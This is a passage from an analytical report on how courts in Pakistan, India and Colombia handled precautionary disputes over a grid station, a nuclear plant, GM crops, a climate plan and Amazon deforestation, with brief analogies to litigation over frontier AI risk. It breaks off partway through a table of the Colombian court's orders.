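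*Resolving Environmental Disputes in Pakistan* (Hassan, 2018), by the residents' lawyer, Parvez Hassan, reprints the documents of the case. In an order of April 1994, the judges, again by consent, added Areesha Zaman, a physicist from a Lahore cancer institute, to the inquiry. She and a NESPAK manager reported in June. Pakistan had no instrument for measuring the fields, so they estimated them from published profiles of power lines and standard calculations. At the nearest house, 20 metres away, they expected a magnetic field of 1.1 to 1.5 microtesla, compared with the international guideline of 100 for the public. They called the health research inconclusive, recommended "prudent avoidance", and said staying within the guideline was enough to achieve it.

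The committee missed the residents' strongest point because it did not compare its estimate with the Swedish study. The Swedish researchers had reported extra leukaemia at fields above 0.2 microtesla, and the committee's estimate for the nearest house was more than five times as high. A field could therefore be far below the official limit and still be in the range that worried the residents. The Swedish finding depended on a handful of sick children and may have been chance, but a judge who read only the committee's conclusions would not have known that the estimate was above the level in the study. An expert panel on AI could make the same mistake if it tested a model against a published standard that left out the danger the petitioner feared.

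It is unclear whether the court ever gave a final ruling. In December 2001 the Islamabad Electric Supply Company, by then responsible for the project, was building the station, and its chief executive told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that NESPAK had given the go-ahead. When city officials and police tried to remove the machinery, soldiers at the site stopped them. Dawn reported the residents' complaints that the judges had received the report years earlier without giving a verdict, and that the committee had neither visited the site nor called the scientists who supported the residents. According to Dawn's *Iesco bound to inform Supreme Court*, the company should have given the judges four weeks' notice before building. ESCR-Net's *Ms. Shehla Zia v. WAPDA, PLD 1994 SC 693* (2015), which relies on an interview with a Pakistani environmental lawyer, says that officials allowed the station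 on the strength of NESPAK's assessment. The residents won the argument about precaution but apparently did not stop the station.

The orders about procedure did better. Parliament passed an environmental protection act in 1997, which ESCR-Net considers at least partly a result of *Shehla Zia*. In April 2024, officials held a public hearing on another 132,000-volt station in Islamabad, and The Express Tribune (2024) reported that such hearings are now compulsory there. Pakistani judges also kept appointing expert commissions in environmental cases. Hassan chaired several of them, including the climate commission in *Leghari*, where the Lahore High Court relied on *Shehla Zia*.

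The 1994 court deliberately left open whether emissions from grid stations are dangerous, but later judges were not always as careful as Akhtar. In 2016 the Supreme Court stopped a grid station planned for an Islamabad park, and The Express Tribune reported that a judge said such stations emit "dangerous rays".

### The Kudankulam nuclear plant

India's Supreme Court considered a much bigger project in 2013. The government had built two 1,000-megawatt Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam, on the country's southern tip, under an agreement first signed with the Soviet Union in 1988. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, thousands of villagers and fishermen protested against the plant. G. Sundarrajan, an environmental campaigner from Chennai, asked the courts to stop it. The Madras High Court ruled against him in August 2012.

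The parties disagreed about whether the plant was safe enough to start, though nobody disputed that a nuclear accident could be catastrophic. After Fukushima, a task force set up by the operator, the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India, had reviewed the design and made 17 recommendations, such as backup water supplies for cooling the reactors and power supplies that a flood could not reach. Sundarrajan's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, argued that the operator should carry out all of them before starting the plant. According to the Supreme Court of India's *G. Sundarrajan Versus Union of India and others* (2013), the government's lawyers said that the operator had already carried out seven and would phase in the rest, and that the plant was "absolutely safe" without them.

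Parliament had decided in the Atomic Energy Act that India should develop nuclear power, and the government had decided, in its agreement with Russia, to build this plant. Justice K. S. Radhakrishnan treated both decisions as policy and held that judges could not consider whether such a policy was wise or fair. They could interfere only if it was "absolutely capricious, unreasonable and arbitrary", or if it broke the constitution or a statute. He added that India should be free to honour its agreement with Russia.

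The judges still had to decide whether the officials had followed the law, including the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board's safety rules, the conditions of the plant's environmental clearances, and the national disaster guidelines. They accepted the assurances of the board, which had inspected the reactors and reviewed the task force's findings.

Justice Dipak Misra used stronger language about the danger in a separate opinion. He said that judges can usually ask a few people to put up with inconvenience for the good of the many, but that a nuclear plant was different because lives were at stake. He wrote that safety measures there "would not tolerate any lapse". But he accepted that the risk could not be zero and that a court cannot become the authority that approves safety measures. He also wrote at length about what the present generation owes to future ones, but he let the plant go ahead.

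On 6 May 2013 the court gave 15 directions. Several repeated what the law already required, such as the regulator's final clearance before the plant could start. Others added new requirements. The board had to inspect the plant at least every three months, the operator had to carry out the 17 recommendations on the timetable it had promised, and the agencies had to run emergency drills. The agencies also had to file a safety report with the court before the plant started. The government had to build a permanent underground store for spent fuel, which the operator said would take five years. The judges also asked the authorities to try to drop the criminal cases against protesters.

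That report was as close as the judges came to continuing supervision. They disposed of the appeals the same day, so Sundarrajan had to file a new case to complain that officials were not complying. In July the regulator cleared the first reactor to start a nuclear chain reaction. According to the Supreme Court of India's later account, he asked the Madras High Court to annul that clearance because officials had not followed the 15 directions. He lost there within weeks, and the Supreme Court rejected his appeal in May 2014. The reactor began commercial operation at the end of that year. The five-year deadline for the permanent fuel store passed in 2018 without India having one.

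The judges relied heavily on a regulator that was not very independent. The board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the government department that ran the operator. India's national auditor had criticised the board's weak legal status in 2012, the year before the judgment. But neither side's lawyers could have taught the two judges enough to decide well for themselves whether a reactor's emergency cooling was adequate. The judges could have appointed their own expert committee, as Pakistan's judges did in *Shehla Zia* and as other judges of India's Supreme Court had done in 2012 in a case about genetically modified crops.

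### Genetically modified crops

The campaigner Aruna Rodrigues and several others filed that case in 2005 over genetically modified crops, which can carry genes from other species that give them new traits, such as producing a poison against insects. Indian farmers had grown cotton of this kind since 2002, and companies were testing other modified crops in open fields. The petitioners said these plants could harm people's health, spread their genes to ordinary crops and wild relatives, and irreversibly damage biodiversity. They wanted all releases halted until independent bodies had tested the crops and published the results.

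India already had a regulator for genetically modified crops, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee in the environment ministry. The petitioners complained that it relied on safety data from the companies seeking approval and did not examine the data properly. In September 2006 the court told the committee to approve no new field trials until further orders. In 2007 it relaxed the ban and allowed trials under conditions that included a distance of 200 metres from neighbouring fields. The court did not restrict the modified cotton that farmers were already growing on millions of hectares.

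In 2010 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public meetings around the country and then, without a court order, stopped the first food crop the regulator had approved, an insect-resistant aubergine. In 2012 the judges appointed a technical expert committee of six scientists to advise them on field trials. That October the committee recommended a ten-year moratorium on trials of insect-resistant food crops. The government and the seed industry objected strongly, and the court replaced a member who had resigned with R. S. Paroda, a former head of India's agricultural research council.

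In the committee's final report of 2013, five members found serious gaps in the regulatory system and wanted no more field trials until officials had fixed them. They also advised against herbicide-tolerant crops in India, partly because poor rural workers earn money by weeding. Paroda disagreed and wrote a separate report. The court had chosen these scientists after consulting both sides, but the judges never adopted the majority's advice, and trials later resumed.

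The dispute finally came to a decision over mustard, which India grows for cooking oil. Mustard plants mostly pollinate themselves, so breeders struggle to cross two varieties into a higher-yielding hybrid. Scientists at the University of Delhi used bacterial genes to make one parent line male-sterile and to restore fertility in the offspring. Another inserted gene makes the plants tolerate the herbicide glufosinate. On 18 October 2022 the regulator recommended releasing the hybrid, and the ministry approved it a week later. On 3 November the court asked the government to hold off, but researchers had already sown some test plots.

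On 23 July 2024, 19 years after Rodrigues filed her petition, the two judges disagreed about the mustard. Justice B. V. Nagarathna found the approval invalid. In her view, the regulator had relied on foreign studies without enough research in Indian conditions, had not properly considered the effects on health and the environment, and had postponed some of the work on honeybees and other pollinators until after the release. She thought this violated the precautionary principle. Justice Sanjay Karol upheld the approval. He found that the regulator had followed the legal procedure and had not acted arbitrarily, and he considered a release with conditions and monitoring consistent with precaution.

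Both judges agreed that a court may review such decisions. They told the government to draw up a national policy on genetically modified crops, preferably within four months, after consulting the states, scientists and farmers. They also wanted better safeguards against conflicts of interest among the experts, and the ministry published draft rules on this at the end of 2024. Because the judges disagreed about the mustard itself, the case had to go to a larger bench, and the court listed it for hearing in April 2025. The pause on planting remained in place pending a decision.

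The court never ruled that the mustard was too risky, but its delay had the precautionary effect of keeping the crop out of farmers' fields. India imports more than half of its cooking oil, and if the hybrid was as safe and productive as its developers believed, the delay had also deprived farmers of several harvests of it.

### Why the results differed

The Islamabad residents who opposed the grid station had the weakest evidence in these cases, a few contested studies and many press cuttings, but Akhtar accepted their case for precaution in full. Sundarrajan could point to Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Rodrigues had the advice of the court's own committee, yet India's judges let the reactors start and did not act on the committee's advice. Judges in both countries avoided ruling on the science, so the relative strength of the evidence mattered less.

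The losses that stopping would cause explain more. Akhtar's order meant a month's study, some public notices and perhaps a change to the plans. Closing Kudankulam would have meant abandoning two nearly finished reactors, on which India had spent billions of dollars, and breaking an agreement with Russia in a country short of electricity. The mustard was in between, because nobody was growing it commercially and a pause took away only a possible benefit. In 2006 the court similarly held up new field trials but left the cotton alone. Petitioners appear to do much better if they sue before people depend on the technology.

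This makes it harder to persuade an Indian court to restrict AI models that hundreds of millions of people already use. Rules for future models might be easier to get, but the judges would still have no power over most of the companies that build them.

Whether a specialist regulator exists seems to matter most, because it changes the question judges ask. In Islamabad the body that wanted to build the station had also decided it was safe. Akhtar could ask whether anyone had studied the danger, and no one had. Kudankulam had a regulator with rules, inspectors and a review of Fukushima, so the judges asked only whether it had done its job. Nagarathna and Karol asked the same question about the crop regulator and gave opposite answers. The judges did not have to decide how much risk a society should accept in any of the three cases.

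Three cases from two countries cannot settle which factor was decisive, especially since the one without a regulator was also the cheapest to pause. The theory also does not fit *Godavarman*, in which India's Supreme Court ran forest policy for decades even though the country's forest departments had plenty of expertise. One difference is that the court in *Godavarman* believed it was enforcing a forest law that officials had ignored, whereas Sundarrajan was largely asking it to overrule officials who said they had complied.

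A petitioner whose main complaint is that a state has no one to check advanced AI would therefore resemble the residents of Islamabad more than Sundarrajan. The Indian Supreme Court's remark that it is not expert in AI would then be a reason to appoint people who are. But if the government created a regulator, even a weak one, judges would probably start deferring to it. The four residents in *Shehla Zia* wanted the grid station somewhere else but won an expert inquiry and a right for the public to be heard, which suggests that an AI petitioner could expect similar relief.

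## Pakistan's climate commission in Leghari, 2015 to 2018

In *Shehla Zia*, Pakistan's Supreme Court asked for a month's study of one grid station. Two decades later, a judge of the Lahore High Court, the top court of Punjab province, used a commission to supervise the government's work on a national climate plan and kept the case open for almost two and a half years. The petition by Asghar Leghari, a farmer, became one of the best-known climate cases in the world, partly because the judge announced at the end that officials had carried out two-thirds of the plan's most urgent actions, although he misdescribed what that figure measured.

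### A farmer and an idle plan

Pakistan's government adopted a National Climate Change Policy in 2012, then a Framework for carrying it out between 2014 and 2030. The Framework contains more than 700 actions on water, farming, forests, energy, disasters and other subjects. Officials had two years to complete the priority actions, five for the short-term ones, and ten or twenty for the rest.

Leghari, who according to ESCR-Net (2023) was a lawyer as well as a farmer, went to court at the end of August 2015. He feared losing his livelihood unless the government found ways to save water or moved farmers to heat-tolerant crops. Relying on *Shehla Zia*, he argued that the federal and Punjab governments had taken no practical action and that this violated his constitutional rights to life and dignity.

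Leghari's own harvests were at stake, so he might have had standing even under the traditional rule. The judge, Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, did not discuss this. He treated the petition as public interest litigation and wrote that he was protecting citizens in general, particularly the "vulnerable and weak segments of the society" who could not come to court themselves.

The Framework was a published commitment, which made the case much easier to decide. Ministers had already chosen the tasks and set the deadlines, so Shah only had to ask whether anyone was doing the work, not what Pakistan should do about climate change. He also did not have to settle a scientific dispute, because the government's own policy listed floods, droughts and shrinking glaciers as threats to the country.

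### Ministries in the courtroom

At the first hearing, on 31 August, Shah sent notices to the ministries and departments covered by the Framework. Four days later, officials from about twenty federal and provincial bodies came to court, including flood engineers, foresters and a legal adviser from the foreign ministry. According to the order of 4 September, the Lahore High Court's *Ashgar Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan* (2015), Sajjad Ahmad, a joint secretary at the Ministry of Climate Change, told Shah that his ministry had sent other departments several reminders that spring and summer. When Shah asked how they had responded, Ahmad "very frankly" replied that the response had by and large not been very positive. Officials from irrigation, agriculture and forestry then failed to show that they were seriously working on the Framework, and asked for more time.

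Shah ruled the same day that "the delay and lethargy of the State" in carrying out the Framework offended citizens' fundamental rights. He told every ministry and department to appoint a climate change focal person, who would work with the climate ministry and answer to the court. They had to list the priority actions they could finish by 31 December 2015. He also asked for names for a commission to help him monitor progress.

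Ahmad then said that he might miss the next hearing because the government was transferring him to Balochistan, a province several hundred miles away. Shah objected that the country had few officials with four years' experience of the subject, and told the government's lawyer to raise the matter with the department that handles postings. Ten days later Ahmad was back in court, still a joint secretary at the climate ministry.

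At that hearing, on 14 September, Shah said it was "quite clear" to him that officials had done no material work on the ground. Two ministries had sent nobody, and he told their senior officials to come to the next hearing and explain why. A forestry official complained that his department was getting no support to train its officers. Shah told Ahmad to arrange the training with the federal ministry before the next hearing, so two weeks after the case began, the Lahore High Court was already dealing with routine government administration.

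In his final judgment, *Asghar Leghari Versus Federation of Pakistan*, Shah (2018) called this method "a rolling review or a continuing mandamus" and described it as inquisitorial, meaning that the judge gathers the facts instead of waiting for each side to present its own. Bhagwati had done much the same for the quarry workers of Faridabad. Shah's case covered a broader subject but met less resistance, because no department publicly opposed a plan the government had written.

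### The commission's design

Shah created the Climate Change Commission on 14 September with 21 members. Fourteen were officials, including the heads of the federal climate, water and finance ministries and of Punjab's irrigation, agriculture and health departments. The chairman was Parvez Hassan, the lawyer who had represented the residents in *Shehla Zia*. Four members came from environmental and policy organisations such as WWF, and the other two were an environmental lawyer and Leghari's own lawyer, Mansoor Usman Awan.

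The commission's legal basis was Order 26 of the civil procedure code, which lets a court appoint commissioners to question witnesses, collect documents or inspect a place. Judges ordinarily use it for small factual matters, such as the position of a disputed boundary. Shah gave the commission these powers, but its task, the "effective implementation" of the policy and the Framework, went far beyond finding facts.

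The other rules were short:

- Five members, including the chairman, made a quorum.
- The commission could add experts, and government departments had to help when it wrote to them.
- Its office was in the Ministry of Climate Change, which paid the office costs.
- It reported whenever the court asked, and could ask the court for orders if it needed help.

The members worked without pay. The commission had no budget for climate projects and could not punish anyone, so its influence depended on the hearings. Hassan wrote, in a judges' conference paper published by the Asian Development Bank, that regular hearings with officials present had "immeasurably enhanced" the commission's effectiveness. The court also numbered its climate orders and put them online promptly.

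Hassan believed that a commission should include the officials who would have to carry out its advice, since they are less likely to ignore a plan they helped write. The drawback was that most members reported on their own departments, and the ministry under supervision paid for the commission's office. He also thought that such commissions work only where experts broadly agree. In *Leghari*, experts agreed on both the danger and the plan, but many disputes over new technology, including AI, would not meet this condition.

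### Why the court chose adaptation

In most environmental cases, the court has authority over the responsible party, so a judge can order a power authority to redesign a grid station or a tannery to stop dumping waste. Shah asked of climate change, "Who is to be penalized and who is to be restrained?" He wrote that the polluter is hard to identify and "by and large falls outside the national jurisdiction". He could not, for example, order an American utility to burn less coal.

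That left two possible remedies. Mitigation means reducing greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, for example by planting trees. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a warmer climate. Pakistan emits little, so even a perfect mitigation order would have had almost no effect on its weather, whereas flood warnings and heat-tolerant crops help people wherever the emissions came from. Shah concluded that for Pakistan adaptation was "largely the way forward".

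In older environmental cases, judges could fine a polluter or order a plant to move or close. Adapting to climate change involves hospitals, food stocks, building permits, irrigation, disaster agencies and much else, which no single prohibition can cover. Shah thought the court should help build the country's capacity to adapt by bringing these bodies together, so his main remedy was a commission. He called this approach climate justice, as distinct from environmental justice.

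The government had reached the same view before the judge did. Its 2012 policy described Pakistan's contribution to global emissions as tiny and adaptation as the more immediate task, and Ahmad had told the court that the country was a victim of global warming. The judge and the government therefore agreed on the remedy, avoiding the conflict that Indian judges faced over Kudankulam.

Shah's reasoning is a sound account of what a court in Lahore can do, but adaptation has limits, and he acknowledged that poorer countries generally have less capacity for it. The 2022 floods did $14.9 billion of damage in Pakistan and caused a further $15.2 billion of economic losses, according to figures in the Supreme Court of Pakistan's *Public Interest Law Association of Pakistan Versus Federation of Pakistan* (2024). Pakistan also has its own polluters. The Framework included actions on energy, and the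 commission advised the country to move away from coal, but a large coal-fired power station opened at Sahiwal, in Punjab, while the case was running. Shah's judgment does not discuss it.

### Twelve meetings

The commission later grew to 30 members, 22 of them officials (Saleem 2024, in *Protecting the Right to Environment*). Hassan wrote that it met twelve times. At its second meeting, in October 2015, it set up six committees to check departments' progress on the priority actions. The committees covered water, agriculture, forests and wildlife, coasts, disasters, and energy. Hassan had persuaded the members to concentrate on the priority actions because later actions would build on them.

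The commission's first report, in January 2016, made sixteen recommendations, all by consensus. The most important concerned funding. While the case was still open, Hassan wrote in *Judicial Commission on Climate Change in Pakistan* that budgets were the biggest obstacle, and warned that without them many priority actions would "merely become a wish list". A commentator in Dawn had already written that the plan lacked only price tags. Shah accepted the funding recommendation but, unlike the Colombian court in its displacement ruling, did not make ministers work out the cost.

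On 18 January 2016 the judge wrote that the policy and Framework had been "almost untouched" before the commission existed and that there had been "modest progress" since. Departments had missed the 31 December deadline. He gave them until June 2016 to finish, but only "as far as the Province of Punjab is concerned". This left out the other three provinces, although a 2010 constitutional amendment had made provinces responsible for the environment. The commission included federal and Punjabi officials but none from the other provincial governments.

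The June 2016 deadline also passed. In February 2017 the commission reported some progress on 144 of the 242 priority actions and asked Punjab's planning department for plans to begin the rest. It had also helped the province's departments choose 15 "climate smart" projects, and the planners approved 13 of them for that year's development budget. The projects made up a tiny share of the budget. The departments had no common definition of "climate smart", and the commission found that the projects varied even in how much they had to do with climate change, so it wrote a guide to address this. Shah made the commission's recommendations binding on the grounds that government officials had helped draft them.

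### What two-thirds means

In the judgment of 25 January 2018, Shah wrote that "66.11% of priority actions under the Framework have been successfully implemented" and credited Hassan and the commission. The figure comes from the commission's last report, dated the day before, which Shah copied into the judgment. By the report's count, the Framework had 735 actions, of which 242 were priority actions. (Ahmad had told the court 734 and 232.) The working groups covered 188 of the priority actions and reported progress on 160, which is 66.1 per cent of the 242.

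The 66.11 per cent figure therefore measures progress, not completion. The commission called the progress "uneven" and wrote that many actions would need more time and resources. It added that nobody had requested or submitted a completion report on any priority action. Elsewhere in the judgment, however, Shah described the 66.11 per cent as "completed".

The figure of 160 is doubtful even as a measure of progress. In the text of the same report, the commission gave the number as 144, or about 60 per cent, the same as a year earlier. Only three of the six groups had sent in new information, and the commission noted that no group had taken up any additional priority actions. It did not explain the difference of 16. The report's tables also disagree. One gives the water group 42 priority actions and another gives it 80, and the totals for all the groups are 188 and 211.

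How much the groups' counts mean also depends heavily on the types of action they included. In a table sorting 211 of the actions by type, 48 concern infrastructure or technology. The others include research, laws and policies, training and public awareness. These may all be useful, but a department can make progress on research by starting a study. The Framework had also called for quick approval of the national water policy. In August 2017 the council where the federal and provincial governments settle shared business took up the draft and sent it back to the ministry. An official could truthfully have reported progress at the end of that year, although Pakistan still had no approved policy.

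It is also hard to tell how much of the progress the case caused. Shah thought the Framework had been almost untouched until he acted. But Hassan wrote that, according to the committees, "many" priority actions were complete by the end of 2015, when the commission was three and a half months old. Either those were small tasks or departments had started them before Leghari sued.

Nobody outside the case checked the figure, and those involved had little reason to. A high number made the departments look diligent, the commission useful and the judge effective, and Leghari's lawyer was a member of the commission. Shah and Hassan had also worked together for years. According to Saleem, Shah was the petitioner in a case about Lahore's air in which the court appointed Hassan to chair a commission, and as chief justice Shah later chose him to lead several more. Shah wrote the preface to Hassan's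 2018 book on the subject. Saleem admires these commissions and has assisted Hassan on some of them, but finds little research on them by anyone other than Hassan. None of this suggests bad faith. The commission was candid about the gaps, and the exaggeration came from Shah.

The 66 per cent figure has spread anyway. The Sabin Center's *Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan*, an entry in a widely used database of climate cases, gives it as the share of priority actions implemented, and so does ESCR-Net.

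In September 2015 officials could not show a judge that they were taking the plan seriously. By the end of 2017, two years after his first deadline, working groups that included officials reported some activity on 60 to 66 per cent of the priority actions. The plan was getting more attention, but these figures are not evidence that farmers had more water or that villages were safer from floods.

Shah later gave a much bleaker assessment. In July 2024, he headed a Supreme Court bench that considered whether the government had a climate change policy. According to The Friday Times' *Govt Has No Plan, Allocated No Funds To Tackle Climate Change*, the judges wrote that the government appeared to have no such policy and to have done nothing "on the ground". The order was interim, and the judges gave the ministry a chance to prove them wrong. They were also exaggerating, since the 2012 policy existed.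 But it is hard to see how Shah could have written this if two-thirds of the priority actions had been complete six years earlier.

### A water policy and a Climate Change Act

The clearest result of the case is the network of focal persons. Shah ordered the departments to appoint them, and by 2018 every provincial line department in Punjab had one. LEAD Pakistan, one of the organisations on the commission, had trained them to include climate change in provincial planning. Without the order, this would probably not have happened so quickly or in so many departments at once.

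The commission's influence on laws and policies is harder to measure. The federal and provincial governments approved the National Water Policy in April 2018, three months after the judgment. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, reports in *Leghari v Federation of Pakistan (Lahore High Court, 2015)*, an entry in its tracker of climate rulings, that the commission wrote the first draft. That seems unlikely, because the Framework already included an instruction to approve "the draft National Water Policy" before the commission existed. More plausibly, the case kept the draft on the agenda, since Shah followed its progress at hearings and told the commission to help get it adopted.

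International IDEA also credits the commission with the first draft of the Punjab Water Act, which the provincial assembly passed in December 2019. The commission's last report mentions a draft water policy for Punjab, which may have influenced the Act, and a draft provincial climate policy awaiting cabinet approval. In November 2026 Punjab was still drafting a climate law, this time with help from the United Nations Development Programme (Ahmad, 2026, *Punjab Drafts Climate Law With UNDP, Modelled on UK And Swiss Acts*).

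Parliament passed the most important measure, the Pakistan Climate Change Act, in March 2017. It provided for a national Climate Change Authority, which would write plans and monitor how officials carried them out, and a fund to pay for projects. Hassan said in 2018 that the commission had discussed such an authority and that the idea was "later included" in the Act. In his earlier paper, however, he wrote that several members wanted an authority but the commission did not recommend one, because the environment had become a provincial matter. The Act also had an international purpose, since the authority was to prepare the climate pledges that Pakistan owed to the United Nations and apply for foreign climate money. Senior federal officials sat on the commission, so its discussions may well have helped bring about the Act. But Shah did not claim to have caused it, and noted only that it had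 become law while the petition was pending.

Shah ordered the government to give effect to the Climate Change Act, but it was slow to comply. In December 2022 the Public Interest Law Association of Pakistan complained to the Supreme Court that neither the authority nor the fund required by the Act existed. Shah was on the bench that heard the case, and in May 2024 he and two colleagues gave the government two weeks to set up the authority, Dawn reported.

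After a constitutional amendment later that year, a new bench took over the case from him. In March 2025 the government's lawyer told the bench that officials had advertised the chairman's job for the third time, because the best earlier candidate turned out to hold two nationalities. The authority's rules were still in draft. According to Dawn, Justice Jamal Khan Mandokhail said that the government should have moved like a leopard but was going at the pace of a tortoise. Ghani (2025) reported in *Ministry seeks Rs1bn to launch Pakistan Climate Change Fund* that in October 2025 the climate ministry was still asking for a billion rupees to start the fund.

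Money remained the main obstacle, as Hassan had warned. In July 2024 the Supreme Court complained that the provinces had set aside nothing for climate change in their new budgets, according to Dawn's *SC raps provinces for ignoring climate change in budgets* (2024). In June 2026 Sherry Rehman, chair of the Senate's climate committee, called the latest cuts to the climate ministry's development budget "shocking" and asked what the authority does that the ministry could not, according to the Express Tribune's *Pakistan's climate fight faces funding cuts* (2026).

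### How the case ended

Shah's judgment lists 28 hearing dates, about one a month from August 2015 to January 2018. He decided the case on the last of them, shortly before he left for the Supreme Court. Hassan told him the commission had achieved its goals and the governments should now take over. Shah agreed in the judgment and reminded the governments that they still had to implement the Framework, finish the water policy and put the 2017 Act into effect.

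Shah dissolved the commission and replaced it with a Standing Committee on Climate Change, to act as a "link between the Court and the Executive". Hassan was again the chairman. Three of the other five members were senior officials, one each from the climate ministry, Punjab's planning department and the province's law office. The federal and provincial governments had to consider the committee's suggestions, but Shah set no dates for it to report and scheduled no further hearings.

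He consigned the petition "to the record" instead of disposing of it, so that the committee could revive the case by asking the court for orders to protect people's rights. He gave this power to the committee without mentioning Leghari, whose lawyer had been on the commission but was not on the committee. If the government stopped work on the plan, a committee with three officials among its six members would have to take the government back to court.

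Shah's successors could have kept supervising if he had left them dates and deadlines. In August 2026 the same High Court ended another environmental case, over smog and groundwater, after eight years, according to The Express Tribune's *8-year climate justice battle at LHC ends* (2026). Shah's case depended heavily on him and on Hassan, and the pressure on departments came from the monthly hearings. Colombia's Constitutional Court avoided this problem by giving the monitoring of its displacement ruling to a special chamber, which could carry on when individual judges retired.

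International IDEA's entry on *Leghari*, last checked in November 2025, rates the case as "Implemented". This is correct in a narrow sense, because departments appointed people, made lists and cooperated with a commission, as Shah had ordered. The organisation also found little public evidence of what the standing committee has done since 2018. When the Public Interest Law Association went to court over the 2017 Act, it started a new case instead of using the file that Shah had left open.

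## Colombia's order to protect the Amazon for future generations, 2018 to 2026

On 31 January 2018, a tribunal in Bogotá agreed to hear a climate case against the Colombian government. The 25 plaintiffs were between 7 and 25 years old and lived in cities listed among those most at risk from climate change. Their lawyers came from Dejusticia, a Bogotá research and advocacy organisation directed by César Rodríguez-Garavito, the scholar who had compared Colombia's structural rulings. The plaintiffs won in the Supreme Court within ten weeks, but Colombia still lost roughly 730,000 hectares of Amazon forest between 2018 and 2025, more than four times the area of Greater London.

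### A promise about 2020

The government had promised in 2015 to bring net deforestation in the Colombian Amazon to zero by 2020, so that regrowth would offset any forest people cleared. The region covers about 35 per cent of the country, according to *Mejorar los conflictos*, an article on the difficulties of the case. Official figures showed forest loss rising from 56,952 hectares in 2015 to 70,074 in 2016. The environment ministry attributed 60 to 65 per cent of the clearing to land grabbing, in which people fell public forest to take over the land. Coca and other illegal crops accounted for another fifth, and illegal mining for 7 to 8 per cent.

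According to the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC4360-2018* (2018), the plaintiffs based their argument on their own life expectancy. They could expect to live to about 78, so they would spend their adult lives between 2041 and 2070 and their old age after that. The government forecast that Colombia would be 1.6 degrees warmer in the first period and 2.14 degrees warmer in the second. The plaintiffs also argued that clearing the Amazon disrupts the water cycle that feeds the high moorlands, or páramos, which supply their cities with water.

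The plaintiffs sued 27 public bodies, and few accepted any blame. The president's office said it had nothing to do with the facts of the case. The agriculture ministry said it lacked the legal power to act, and the parks service said it was doing its job with the means it had. But the environmental office of the Procuraduría, a state watchdog, supported the plaintiffs, as did several universities, six Indigenous associations and the American climate scientist James Hansen.

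### Turning a shared harm into a personal one

The Bogotá tribunal rejected the claim on 12 February because it concerned a shared interest, and such claims normally belong in a popular action rather than a tutela. It added that the need for urgent or complicated measures did not make the popular action unsuitable, and that the plaintiffs had not proved irreparable harm.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 5 April. Colombian case law already allowed an exception, and the judges listed its four conditions:

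- the damage to a shared right must also damage somebody's fundamental right;
- the claimant must be the person directly affected;
- the violation must be proven or threatened, not hypothetical;
- the judge's order must aim mainly to restore individual rights, even if it protects shared ones along the way.

On the first condition, the judges reasoned that nobody can enjoy life, health, freedom or dignity without a healthy environment. On the second, they held that children may file a tutela without their parents, and that these children were defending their own interests. The government's own deforestation figures met the third. The judges also thought the measures were urgent and the boundary between the two procedures is hard to draw in practice, so fundamental rights should prevail.

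The judges gave the fourth condition very little attention. A plan to save a forest that covers a third of Colombia protects everyone in the country, so it is hard to see how restoring the rights of 25 people could be its main aim. The judges also left the second condition with little effect by writing that the harm affected all Colombians, which would make every Colombian a directly affected person. Three of the seven judges dissented, and one more dissent would have sent the plaintiffs back to the popular action.

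If other judges accepted this reasoning, a petitioner worried about catastrophic AI risk could easily meet the first two conditions. The third would be much harder to meet. Colombian officials had satellite images of the deforestation, but nobody has comparable evidence of a catastrophe that has not begun. The petitioner would have to rely on the word "threatened" and persuade a judge that the warnings of scientists and AI companies are more than a hypothesis.

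### Precaution without much doubt

The court then applied three principles of environmental law: precaution, fairness between generations, and solidarity. The precautionary principle matters most when experts disagree, as they did over the grid station in *Shehla Zia*. The Colombian judges hardly needed it, because they thought that the danger, its irreversibility and the scientific certainty were all evident. They did not say what the state must do when the danger is in doubt. Akhtar's 1994 judgment in *Shehla Zia* is the better authority on that question.

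The evidence was also less certain than the judges believed. They wrote that emissions from clearing the Amazon would warm Colombia by up to 2.7 degrees by the end of the century, and that future generations would suffer unless deforestation fell to zero. But that forecast is based on global emissions, of which Colombia produces well under 1 per cent, so the country could end deforestation and still experience most of the warming. The likely effects on rainfall and rivers were a better reason to act, because the forest influences them more directly.

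The judges wrote that deforestation in the Amazon had risen by 44 per cent between 2015 and 2016, but the hectares they gave in the same sentence show a rise of 23 per cent. The plaintiffs had correctly given 44 per cent as the increase for the whole country.

None of this made the ruling unreasonable, since the government had promised to stop the forest loss, which was growing. The forest and the people cutting it down were also in Colombia, which gave Colombian judges an advantage over Shah, who could not order foreign polluters to do anything. A Colombian court hearing a claim about frontier AI would, like Shah, be unable to give orders to the foreign companies responsible.

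### Rights for the unborn and for a forest

The judges based the environmental rights of future generations on the solidarity of the human species and on nature's value in itself. They reasoned that natural resources also belong to people who do not yet exist, who deserve the same environmental conditions as the living. This created what they called a binding legal relationship, which limits the freedom of people alive now, who must not damage what later generations will need.

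The plaintiffs called themselves the future generation, but they were already alive, and the court let them sue over their own rights. The judges therefore did not have to decide who may speak for people born in 2100, or how to weigh those people's interests against the needs of a farmer who wants to plant a field today. In *Colombia*, a study of the ruling's impact in the Amazonian department of Caquetá, Sánchez Jaramillo (2021) describes the court as having declared both the Amazon and future generations subjects of rights. The judges spoke of rights in both cases, but they formally gave that status only to the Amazon.

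The Supreme Court borrowed the idea of giving the Amazon rights from Colombia's Constitutional Court, which in 2016 had declared the Atrato, a river polluted by illegal gold mining, a subject of rights. The Constitutional Court also told the government and the river's communities to appoint guardians for it. The Supreme Court appointed no guardians for the Amazon. It made the state and local governments responsible for protecting the forest, although it had just found that they were neglecting it. The Amazon's new status may have symbolic value, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights endorsed rights for nature in its 2025 climate opinion, but the Supreme Court gave no one the role of going to court on the forest's behalf.

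A claim about catastrophic AI risk would probably rely less on harm to future generations than a climate claim does. Many who warn of this risk expect the danger within years or decades, so the petitioner would be among the possible victims.

### Five orders

The court set short deadlines, which ran from the day each body received notice of the ruling.

| Who had to act | What they had to do | Deadline |
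|---|---|---|
| All the defendants, within their powers | Step up action against deforestation while they prepared the plans, including urgent complaints to the authorities | 48 hours |
| The president's office and the environment and agriculture ministries | Write a short-, medium- and long-term plan to counteract deforestation, with the plaintiffs, affected communities and the interested public | 4 months |
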